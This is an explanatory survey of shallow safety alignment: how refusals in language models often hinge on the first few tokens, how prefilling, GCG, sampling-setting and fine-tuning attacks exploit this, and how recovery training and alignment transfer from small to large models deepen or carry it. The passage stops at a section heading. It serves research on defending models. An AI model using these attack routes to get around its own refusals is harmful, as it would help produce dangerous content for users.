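# Deepening safety alignment beyond the first tokens, and whether it survives transfer from a small model to a large one

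## How refusals can be shallow, and how a small model's alignment reaches a large one

Safety alignment trains a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. In many models, this training changes little beyond the first few words of an answer. Such a model refuses dependably when it begins the answer itself, but if someone else supplies the opening of a harmful answer, it tends to continue. Researchers call this shallow safety alignment and have proposed several ways to deepen it. A separate line of research tries to save the cost of aligning large models by aligning a small one and transferring the result. This raises the question of whether the large model gains the full depth of the small model's alignment or only its opening refusal.

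### Tokens, training, and the distance between two models

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The software then picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. As Lambert (2025) sets out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the probability of a whole text is therefore a product of next-token probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens,

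$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and most of the arguments about transfer depend on that sum.

A base model has learned only to continue text. Lambert prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then drifts into executive orders, gambling law and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers the same prompt in two sentences and stops. That further training also provides most of a model's safety, and it takes two main forms.

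In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model written examples of good answers, and training raises the probability of each next token in them. Preference training works on whole answers. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, developers fit a second model (the reward model) to those choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains on the pairs directly, without a separate reward model. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and measures both against the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training.

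Both methods need a way to say how far the trained model has moved from its reference, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{v}P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are two models' probabilities for the next token $v$. The divergence is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they differ more. A lemma in *Sparse but Critical* (2026) shows that the KL divergence between two models' whole answers is the sum of the expected divergences at each token position, so one can measure how much each position contributes to the total.

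### What makes safety shallow

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) named the problem shallow safety alignment, which it defines as alignment that changes the base model's next-token probabilities mainly over the very first tokens of the answer, just enough to produce a basic refusal. With deep safety alignment, the model can still recover and refuse after a harmful answer has begun. A harmful start consists of the opening tokens of such an answer, placed in the model's output for it to continue.

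In the preprint of the same paper, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) consider an extreme case of shallow alignment, in which alignment has cut the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, but the rest still follows with probability one once that token is in place. The whole answer therefore has probability zero. The model would get a perfect score on a safety test based only on its answers to questions, even though it would still complete the harmful answer if given the first token.

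*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formally defines shallow alignment by two conditions. Up to some position $t_1$, the aligned model's next-token probabilities are close to those in the alignment data. After some later position $t_2$, they are close to those of the base model. The definition sets no limit on $t_2$, so a model whose alignment holds for five hundred tokens could also count as shallow, though in practice people use the term when $t_2$ is only a handful of tokens. It seems better to measure depth than to treat it as a property a model has or lacks.

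The argument that ordinary safety training is shallow rests on four observations by Qi and colleagues. They used small open models from two families, Meta's Llama-2 and Google's Gemma, and HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

Refusals mostly begin with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the aligned 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the requests, and the aligned Gemma model opened with "I am unable" on 96.7%. This alone is weak evidence of shallow alignment, since a deeply aligned model might well open the same way.

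The next observation concerns the base models, which have had no safety training. Qi and colleagues placed a refusal phrase at the start of the base model's answer and let it continue. These are the shares of harmful answers:

| Forced opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| none | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
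| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Starting a base model's answer with the first five or six words of a refusal makes it behave mostly like the aligned model. The base model has learned from ordinary writing that a text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Lyu and colleagues measured this tendency at each token position in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For both refusals and harmful answers, the base model's average probability for the actual next token climbs steeply after the first few tokens and then levels off, so the model can predict either kind of answer fairly well once it has started.

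Training could therefore produce safe behaviour by changing only the opening of a response. To test whether this had happened, Qi and colleagues used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate harmful answers to the 330 requests. At every position in those answers, they compared the aligned model's next-token probabilities with the base model's. For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the total KL divergence is in the opening. This is a fair reading, but the curve only shows where the two models differ along a harmful answer. It does not literally divide up the total, because the lemma about sums holds for text that the aligned model itself would write, and these answers came from another model. A separate literature examines why training would mainly change the opening.

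Qi and colleagues also tested the aligned models' behaviour by prefilling, which means giving a model the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer and letting it continue. The share of harmful completions was near zero with no prefilled tokens and rose quickly to more than half as $k$ grew.

### Two measures of depth

The third and fourth observations each give a way of measuring how deep a model's safety goes, and later work uses both.

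One can measure how far the aligned model differs from the reference at each token of a harmful answer, using either the KL divergence or the log-ratio. The log-ratio is the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability after alignment to its probability before. It covers only the token that appears in the text, while the KL divergence averages log-ratios over all the tokens the aligned model might have written there. In a shallowly aligned model, both measures start far from zero (the log-ratios of harmful tokens are negative) and soon move towards it.

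A token's log-ratio can be large even when the KL divergence at its position is small. Suppose that, after a harmful start to a response, alignment has raised the probability of a token that opens a refusal from one in a million to one in a thousand. The token's log-ratio is 6.9, but the KL divergence at that position is only about 0.006, too small to see on a plot. A flat KL curve therefore doesn't quite prove that alignment changed nothing.

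Log-ratio results also suggest that "near zero" is a simplification for some models. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, retrained models whose built-in safeguards had been removed, using DPO, and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer up to position 128. Standard DPO still suppressed the tokens at positions 20 to 100, by an average of 3.3, compared with 9.0 for their own method, which presents the training pairs in order from easy to hard.

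The choice of reference model also matters. Post-training changes tone, format and much else besides safety, and divergence from the raw base model reflects all of these changes. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to a decision. The safety-trained model and a version without the safety training both differ sharply from the base model from the first token to the last. They differ from each other mostly in the assessment, with a peak around the token that carries the decision, and only this comparison isolates safety. *SAVeR²* (2026), which aligns reasoning models, addresses the problem by measuring divergence from the base model on both safety data and general data. The divergence stays high throughout on safety data and low on general data.

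The other measure of depth is the prefilling test, run with harmful starts of several lengths. It plots the attack success rate (ASR), the share of requests on which the tested model gives a harmful answer, against the length of the harmful start. This is closer to what matters in practice, and it needs no access to a reference model. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) ran the test on five models with affirmative openings of 5 to 25 tokens and found an average ASR of 49.6%, close to what Qi and colleagues had seen on older models.

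Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested much longer harmful openings. They fine-tuned a GPT model to be harmful, collected answers from it averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and used up to the first 2,500 tokens as openings. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, a 25-token opening cut refusals from about 100% to below 10% for ordinary aligned models, including gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI released in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the strongly deep-aligned models, fell below 25% at 100 tokens. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Google's Gemma-2 with training meant to deepen its safety still refused in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary version refused in 1.3% at best. Deepening therefore works, but the protection weakens as the harmful opening gets longer.

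Zhang and colleagues counted refusals by searching the next 50 tokens for stock phrases, while Qi and colleagues had a judge look for harm. A response that trails off into vague, harmless text counts as neither a refusal nor a successful attack, so a refusal rate of 10% does not imply an attack success rate (ASR) of 90%.

The curve of log-ratios shows what alignment changed and where, which is the information the transfer methods use, but it doesn't show whether the change was enough to stop a harmful answer. The prefilling test checks this for the openings tried, without showing what could be extracted from the model and used elsewhere.

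### The implicit reward is a sum over tokens

To pass a small model's alignment to another model, one needs to write down what alignment did to it. DPO contains a formula for this. RLHF looks for the model that earns the most reward without straying far from its reference:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

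The constant $\beta$ sets the price of straying. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference probability of each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, and divides by a number $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

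The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we compare answers to the same prompt, and we can leave it out. The remaining term, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole answer, is the implicit reward. It is positive for answers that alignment made more likely and negative for answers that it made less likely.

The formula applies even to a model trained without DPO or any explicit reward. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* that any fine-tuned model is the exact solution of such a problem for some reward, namely its own log-ratio against the model it started from. A developer who has a small model's weights from before and after safety training can therefore compute its implicit reward for any text.

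The reward's content still depends on which model counts as "before". Mitchell and colleagues use the raw pre-trained model. DPO normally uses the model after supervised fine-tuning as its reference, and if a model learned its refusals during that stage, a log-ratio against this reference won't include them.

Now the product from the beginning comes in. An answer's probability is a product over tokens in both models, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum:

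$$r(x,y)=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

The sum has one term per token, and each term is $\beta$ times the log-ratio used above to measure depth. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) showed that if a DPO model has reached its optimum, the term at a token equals the reward for that token plus the change in how well the rest of the answer is expected to turn out. A token can therefore have a large term because of what it leads to, and the first word of a refusal strongly affects what follows. *Se-DPO* (2026) uses these terms to decide which tokens deserve the most weight in training.

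As an invented example of shallow safety, suppose a harmful answer has 100 tokens and $\beta$ is 1. Alignment gives the first three tokens log-ratios of −6, −3 and −1, and each of the other 97 a log-ratio of −0.001. The sum is about −10.1, so the whole answer is roughly 24,000 times less likely than it was before alignment. But the first three tokens account for −10 of that sum. Given those three tokens, the remaining 97 are still about 91% as likely as they were in the reference model. A model that spreads the same −10.1 evenly along the answer would behave very differently in a prefilling test, but the total cannot distinguish the two models.

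### Why align a small model first

The most obvious reason to transfer alignment from a small model to a large one is cost. RLHF involves training several models and generating text from one of them throughout, which is more expensive for larger models. Mitchell and colleagues consider a developer who can afford to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Falcon model but not the 180-billion-parameter one. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) leaves the large model frozen for the same reason, and steers it with the difference in log-probability between a small tuned model and its untuned version.

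Alignment trained once can also be reused across models. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to image and video generators. The transfer improved every model it was tried on, and the paper concludes that a family of models can reuse the result of one reinforcement-learning run if they share the same internal (latent) space. The argument for reuse is even stronger when the small model's safety is expensive to produce. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, start from a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into pretraining itself. Its safety survives later fine-tuning unusually well, but most developers can't repeat such pretraining for every new model, and the small model is noticeably worse at general tasks. The researchers therefore want to transfer only its safety.

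There are five main ways to transfer alignment from a small aligned model to a larger, strong model. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (Zhu, He and colleagues, 2024) trains the strong model until its own log-ratios match the small model's implicit reward. Mitchell and colleagues skip the training and add the small model's log-ratio at each token, its logit shift, to the strong model's scores as the strong model writes. A third, simpler method has the small model write the opening of each answer and the strong model write the rest. A fourth mixes the two models' next-token predictions throughout the answer. The fifth is on-policy distillation, which Shang and colleagues use. The strong model writes its own answers and learns to match the small model's probabilities at each token.

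If the small model's alignment is shallow, all five methods give the strong model little safety signal after the first few tokens. This follows from their formulas, without any experiment. Suppose the strong model is fifteen tokens into a harmful answer. The small model's log-ratios at that point are close to zero, so the logit shift barely changes the strong model's scores. Training on the implicit reward targets the total over the whole answer, and nearly all of that total comes from the first few tokens. A small model that writes only the opening doesn't choose any of the later tokens. Mixing and distillation use the small model's probabilities directly, and after a harmful start those are almost the same as an unaligned small model's.

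## Why ordinary safety training stops after the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the first token of a harmful answer has probability zero, so the whole answer does too. Training that only lowers the probability of whole harmful answers then can't lower it any further. For a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$, deep alignment would keep $\pi(h_{>k}\mid x,h_{\le k})$ low for every $k$ up to some large number, so that the model is unlikely to continue the answer even when given its first $k$ tokens. Ordinary training has no term for this.

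Qi and colleagues give two reasons why safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates answers that people wrote, and people don't write answers that give the first step of something dangerous and then apologise. In RLHF, the reward model scores answers that the model wrote itself. Once the model opens with a refusal every time, harmful openings almost disappear from its samples, so the reward model never penalises what would have followed them. Qi and colleagues link this to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where a learner can't improve in situations it never visits, but they don't develop the connection.

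### Where the training signal vanishes

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, makes a stronger claim, that shallow alignment is the best possible solution to the usual training objective. The argument is purely mathematical, with no experiments. It assumes a fixed function $\mathrm{Harm}(y)$ that grades each complete answer between 0 and 1 and depends only on the text. Training then minimises

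$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much harm counts against straying from the base model.

Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens and assuming that the model writes the rest. This forecast might be 0.5 before the answer begins, then drop to 0.05 if the answer starts with "I cannot" or rise to 0.9 if it starts with "Sure". Because the forecast already averages over every token the model might write next, the next token doesn't change it on average, which makes the sequence of forecasts a martingale. Young calls the average squared change in the forecast at position $t$ the harm information $I_t$. The sum of $I_t$ over all positions equals the total variance of harm.

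The gradient, meaning the direction and strength of the push that training gives the model's weights, then splits by position:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}]=\sum_t\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

When the model picks token $t$, earlier changes in the forecast of harm are already fixed, and later changes average out to zero. Only the change at $t$ remains, so a position contributes to training only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

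If the first $k$ tokens determine how harmful the answer will be, the forecast is constant after them, so the covariance is zero and later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. Young calls the smallest such $k$ the harm horizon. A graded version of the result covers answers whose harm is mostly determined by the opening. In that case, the size of the gradient at a position is at most a constant times $\sqrt{I_t}$, and for small $\lambda$, the KL divergence that training leaves there is at most of order $\lambda^2 I_t$. On this view, deepening alignment requires changing the objective, because neither more data nor better optimisation would do it.

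The exact theorem requires a grader that ignores everything after token $k$, because a model with a softmax output gives every continuation some probability. Such a grader would have to give a completed set of harmful instructions the same score as one that breaks off after ten words with a refusal. A more realistic grader would give the completed answer 1 and the abandoned one 0. The exact solution to the RLHF problem, described in the previous section, multiplies each answer's base probability by $\exp(-\lambda\,\mathrm{Harm}(y))$. With the more realistic grader, this ideal solution is deep, because it raises the odds of recovering after a harmful start of any length by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$.

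Training could still fail to reach it, and the gradient formula shows why. Each term is an average over openings that the model writes itself. If the model produces a particular harmful opening once in a million answers, anything it could learn from that opening gets a weight of one in a million. This is Qi and colleagues' second reason in mathematical form, and it seems more secure than the claim that shallow alignment is optimal.

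The KL result also assumes that each position has its own parameters, but a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Changing those weights to fix the opening also changes later predictions. In an appendix, Young shows that this can keep the KL divergence above zero beyond the harm horizon, but that the change there is uncorrelated with harm. A testable consequence is that, late in a harmful answer, an ordinarily aligned model will differ from its base model but be no more likely to start refusing.

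### A penalty for failing to recover

Young's remedy is an extra term in the objective. It needs a set $R$ of recovery tokens, such as those that begin "Sorry" or "I cannot", and a collection $Q$ of harmful texts. At every position in those texts, the model pays for the probability it does not give to recovery:

$$\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{\,t-1}\big(1-\pi(R\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

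Here $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\gamma \le 1$ can weaken it at later positions. The harmful texts come from $Q$, not from the model, so the signal persists as the model learns to refuse.

Beyond the harm horizon, the new objective's exact solution raises the log-odds of a recovery token by $\mu\gamma^{t-1}$. If the log-odds rise by 5, a recovery probability of 1% becomes 60%, but a probability of one in a million becomes only about 0.015%. The penalty needed grows with the logarithm of the initial odds against recovery, so it could be impractically large deep inside a harmful answer.

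The penalty may also reduce general ability. With $\gamma=1$ the protection is equally strong at every depth, but the total divergence from the base model grows without limit as answers get longer. Setting $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the total bounded, but a long enough harmful start can then get past the protection. The penalty is also crude, since a model can satisfy it by writing "Sorry" and then continuing the harmful answer. Young offers it mainly as a theoretical basis for training on refusals that follow harmful starts, which the next section covers.

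### Predictable text and undertrained positions

Lyu and colleagues explain shallowness without any measure of harm. They start from autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue whatever text has begun. Formally, a base model has this property on a set of texts if, for any small $\epsilon$, there is a position after which it always gives the actual next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$.

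Supervised fine-tuning raises the logit of each correct token by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives it. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01, $1-p$ is 0.99. If it gives a word in the middle of the refusal a probability of 0.99, $1-p$ is only 0.01. Nearly all the learning therefore happens at the opening. Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and show that it persists over many training steps if the steps are small enough. By the same argument, small changes in the weights hardly affect the prediction of the next harmful token where the base model is already confident in it.

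Their measurements support only a weak form of the argument. In the two Llama base models they tested, the average probability of the actual next token levels off at around 0.5, far from the near-certainty in the definition. With $\epsilon=0.5$, their bound is 1, which rules nothing out because the bounded quantity is always below 1. They seem right to describe the result as evidence for a "soft" analogue of the property, in which later tokens give a weaker push than the opening but still give some.

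In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI 2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training affects the first tokens most because of their position. Early tokens receive stronger gradients, they argue, because they depend on less preceding text and influence every later prediction, while late tokens affect little beyond their own term in the loss. On this account, safety training would start to change the model's behavior throughout the answer but complete the change only near the start. On Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the KL divergence from the base model fell from about 1.8 at the first tokens to about 0.5 within twenty tokens.

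They looked for the unfinished parts by counting base-favoured tokens, which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. The count was higher after harmful openings than on ordinary requests (about 45 against 30 at the first positions, 35 against 25 from the fifteenth on), and most of these tokens were punctuation, line breaks and other formatting. This is weak evidence of incomplete learning, because probabilities add up to one in both models, so the base model must favour some tokens wherever the two differ. The count also falls at later positions, where one would expect unfinished learning to be more visible.

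Their intervention is more persuasive. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was writing, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more, in proportion to the gap between the two models' logits. When responses began with four harmful tokens, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%. So the remaining differences between the aligned and base models favour safe responses, and amplifying them was enough to stop nearly all of these attacks. This counts against the idea that late changes have nothing to do with harm, although four tokens in may still be within the harm horizon.

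The preprint *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also built the correction into the weights by training on harmful texts. The training target exaggerated the difference between the aligned and base models by a fifth, and a penalty suppressed the 100 most base-favoured tokens at each position. With longer harmful starts, the attack success rate fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct.

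### Telling the explanations apart

These explanations lead to different predictions about a training text in which a refusal follows a long harmful start. The first word of that refusal is very improbable, so if Lyu and colleagues are right, it should produce a large gradient at any depth. If position itself weakens gradients, this one should shrink as the refusal moves later. On Young's analysis, there is a training signal wherever a refusal would still change the expected harm, provided that training includes such texts.

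The evidence so far favours the explanation that later tokens teach the model little because they surprise it less, over the explanation that training has little effect at late positions. Qi and colleagues deepened a model's alignment by training it on refusals that began up to 100 tokens into the answer, which would be hard if training barely worked that late. They also measured gradients by position while undoing a model's safety training. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful answers, the loss and gradients were largest at the first few tokens, where the text was most surprising to the aligned model. This result fits both explanations, because the most surprising tokens were also the earliest. A direct test would measure gradients during safety training, on texts whose surprising token comes late.

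Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a refusal at the start keeps the rest of the answer safe. They inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal and had the model continue. More than 75% of the continuations were harmful on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it. An opening refusal therefore predicts a safe answer only if the model writes the whole answer itself. When they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to the refusal after such passages, choosing for each example the insertion most likely to make the attack succeed, the attack success rate fell to between 2.7% and 5.9%. Measuring alignment depth from the start of the answer misses this weakness, because the model has to be able to stop wherever the harmful text appears.

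### Deeper suppression from preference pairs

Preference training gives late tokens more of a chance than the arguments above suggest. DPO's training pairs contain complete unsafe answers, so the model meets late harmful tokens whether or not it would write them. For one pair, with safe answer $y^+$ and unsafe answer $y^-$, a DPO step moves the weights along

$$\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta m)\big)\Big[\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})-\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})\Big].$$

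Here $m$ is the log-ratio of the whole safe answer minus that of the unsafe one, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The formula pushes down the probability of every token in the unsafe answer with the same weight, $1-\sigma(\beta m)$. This weight starts at one half and shrinks as $m$ grows, no matter which tokens made it grow. If the first few tokens alone bring $\beta m$ to 5, the weight falls to about 0.007 and the probabilities of the late tokens almost stop changing.

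Kumar and colleagues changed the order in which DPO uses its training pairs. For each prompt, the untrained model wrote an answer, and they scored the pair by how much closer in meaning that answer was to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They sorted about 7,400 pairs from easy to hard and divided them into three stages. Within each stage, training started with the easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones. After each stage, the model trained so far became the new reference model.

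They then ran a prefilling test with 400 harmful starts of 20 tokens each. The table gives the attack success rates, including those for training with only some of the ingredients:

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (safeguards removed) | 88.2% | 88.8% | 82.0% |
| standard DPO | 41.6% | 60.0% | 34.2% |
| easy-to-hard order only | 36.3% | 59.3% | 26.8% |
| growing pool, fixed reference | 35.4% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
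| three stages with new references, random order within each | 36.9% | 43.0% | 24.9% |
| full method | 29.1% | 23.5% | 15.3% |

Sorting the pairs had little effect by itself, least of all on Qwen. New reference models probably help because they reset the weight in the formula, rather than because of the pairs' difficulty. At the start of each stage the model equals its reference, so $m$ returns to zero and the weight returns to one half. Training can then change the probability of every token again, including those whose probabilities had stopped changing.

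The full method roughly tripled the suppression of unsafe tokens, both over the whole measured stretch and at positions 20 to 100 (the rise from 3.3 to 9.0 mentioned earlier). It therefore strengthened suppression throughout, without shifting it towards later tokens. The result still shows that shallowness isn't inevitable, since predictions at late positions changed a lot without any training examples of a refusal after a harmful start.

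Even standard DPO made each of those late tokens about 27 times less likely on average, but between a third and three fifths of the harmful starts still succeeded. Making one harmful wording unlikely doesn't prevent the model from using another. The test may also overstate the failures somewhat, because the judge, GPT-4o-mini, read the harmful start together with the continuation.

The gain depended on model size. In single runs on the Qwen3 family, the full method cut the average attack success rate by 26 to 27 percentage points at 4 and 8 billion parameters, but by only 5 at 1.7 billion, where standard DPO already worked fairly well. The curriculum may therefore add little for someone who plans to align a small model and transfer the result.

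### The late terms of the implicit reward

Each token's term in the implicit reward is $-\beta$ times the suppression that Kumar and colleagues measured. With their $\beta$ of 0.1, the term for an unsafe token between positions 20 and 100 averages −0.33 after standard DPO and −0.90 after the full method, which adds up to about −27 and −73 over those 81 positions. A small model's implicit reward can therefore include a large signal from tokens beyond the opening, if the reference is the model from before all three stages. The reward would leave out what the first two stages taught if it were measured against the last stage's reference.

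The prefilling results show that a model can have large late terms on harmful tokens and still fail to refuse. A model can also recover when those terms are small. For example, if Young's exact solution raises the log-odds of recovery by 5 at every position, and the base model starts to recover with probability 0.0001 at each token, the trained model does so with probability 0.015. Over 100 tokens, the trained model has a 77% chance of breaking off the harmful answer, compared with 1% for the base model. Yet the log-ratio of each harmful token is only about −0.015, and all 100 add up to −1.5, because almost all of the change is in the recovery tokens, which a finished harmful answer doesn't contain. Testing whether a small model has deep safety to pass on therefore requires computing its log-ratios for refusals that begin after a harmful start, as well as for the harmful text itself.

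## Recovery examples: training a model to refuse after a harmful start

The most direct way to make a model likely to refuse partway through a harmful answer is to train it on texts in which this happens. Qi and colleagues had to build these texts, which they call safety recovery examples, because human writers don't produce them and aligned models almost never do.

### The training texts and the loss

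Each example is built from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful requests, mostly from an existing set written to probe models for harmful behaviour, and made sure that none appeared in their tests. They generated the refusals with Llama-2-7B-Chat and the harmful answers with a copy of the same model whose safety training they had undone. To make a training text, they kept the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer and put the refusal straight after them.

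For a harmless illustration, suppose that cake recipes were forbidden. Someone asks how to bake a sponge cake, and the training answer reads:

> Step 1: Beat the butter and the sugar until I cannot fulfill your request. I'm not able to help with baking.

The "harmful" start runs up to the word "until", and the refusal breaks in mid-sentence.

Training then minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big].$$

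The first term makes the refusal more likely, given the request and the first $k$ harmful tokens. Those tokens are only context, so the model isn't trained to write them. Half the time $k$ is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal, and otherwise it is a random whole number from 1 to 100. In the second term, $x'$ is an ordinary instruction from the public Alpaca dataset and $y'$ is the original model's answer. This term preserves the model's normal behaviour. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.2, so Qi and colleagues filled each training batch with 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones.

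This is very little training. Ten passes through 256 triplets in batches of 16 take 160 steps and use 2,560 safety texts. About half of those have no harmful start, which leaves roughly 13 texts for each harmful-start length from 1 to 100 tokens.

Lyu and colleagues argue that a model learns most from surprising tokens. In a recovery example, the one very surprising token is the first word of the refusal, which suggests why so little recovery training might be enough. The training would then mostly teach the model to switch from answering to refusing, repeating the shortcut of ordinary safety training at a hundred later positions. This is an inference, because Qi and colleagues did not measure gradients during recovery training.

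### Results on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Qi and colleagues tested the model before and after recovery training with three kinds of attack. Besides prefilling, they used GCG, which searches for a string of characters that, added to the request, makes an opening such as "Sure, here is" likely. The third attack samples answers under many different settings for randomness and keeps the most harmful one. These are the attack success rates:

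| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefilling result is strong. The harmful starts in the test came from a different model (the jailbroken GPT-3.5-Turbo) than those in the training data, so Llama-2 had not just learned to spot one model's style. GCG still succeeded almost one time in five, but that figure is close to a worst case because Qi and colleagues ran the attack ten times and averaged the three most successful runs.

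Qi and colleagues also repeated their comparison with the base model along harmful answers. After the training, the KL divergence at later tokens was much higher than in the original Llama-2-7B-Chat. To illustrate what that could mean for transfer, suppose that at some point in a harmful answer the trained model begins a refusal with probability 0.9 and the base model with probability 0.0001. The KL divergence there is about 8. The log-ratio of the refusal token is 9.1, and if all other tokens shrink in proportion, the log-ratio of the next harmful token is −2.3. A small model with this training should therefore have log-ratios of large magnitude at later tokens, on both refusals and harmful text, though Qi and colleagues measured only the divergence.

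General usefulness fell slightly, with the win rate on AlpacaEval dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. In this benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Few of the instructions sound dangerous, so the score would barely change if the model had become too quick to refuse.

The paper's appendix reports that after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the original model answered 88.9% of harmful requests and the recovery-trained model answered 55.2%. When the training data included a hidden trigger phrase, the rates were closer, at 90.9% and 80.0%. Fine-tuning on ordinary data did far less damage to the recovery-trained model. The original model's rate was 23.4% after training on chat summaries and 15.4% after training on database queries, compared with 2.1% and 3.8% for the recovery-trained model. Much of this benefit is possible without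 recovery examples. When Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, the original model's rates on the same two datasets were only 3.8% and 3.3%.

Those tests gave the model the harmful request directly, without a harmful start. Zhang and colleagues tested recovery itself and found it much more fragile. Given a 100-token harmful start, their recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused about 90% of the time. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset, it refused about 10% of the time. The models and measures differ, but the two results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can remove most of a model's ability to recover while leaving its refusal of direct requests mostly intact.

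### What the harmful starts contribute

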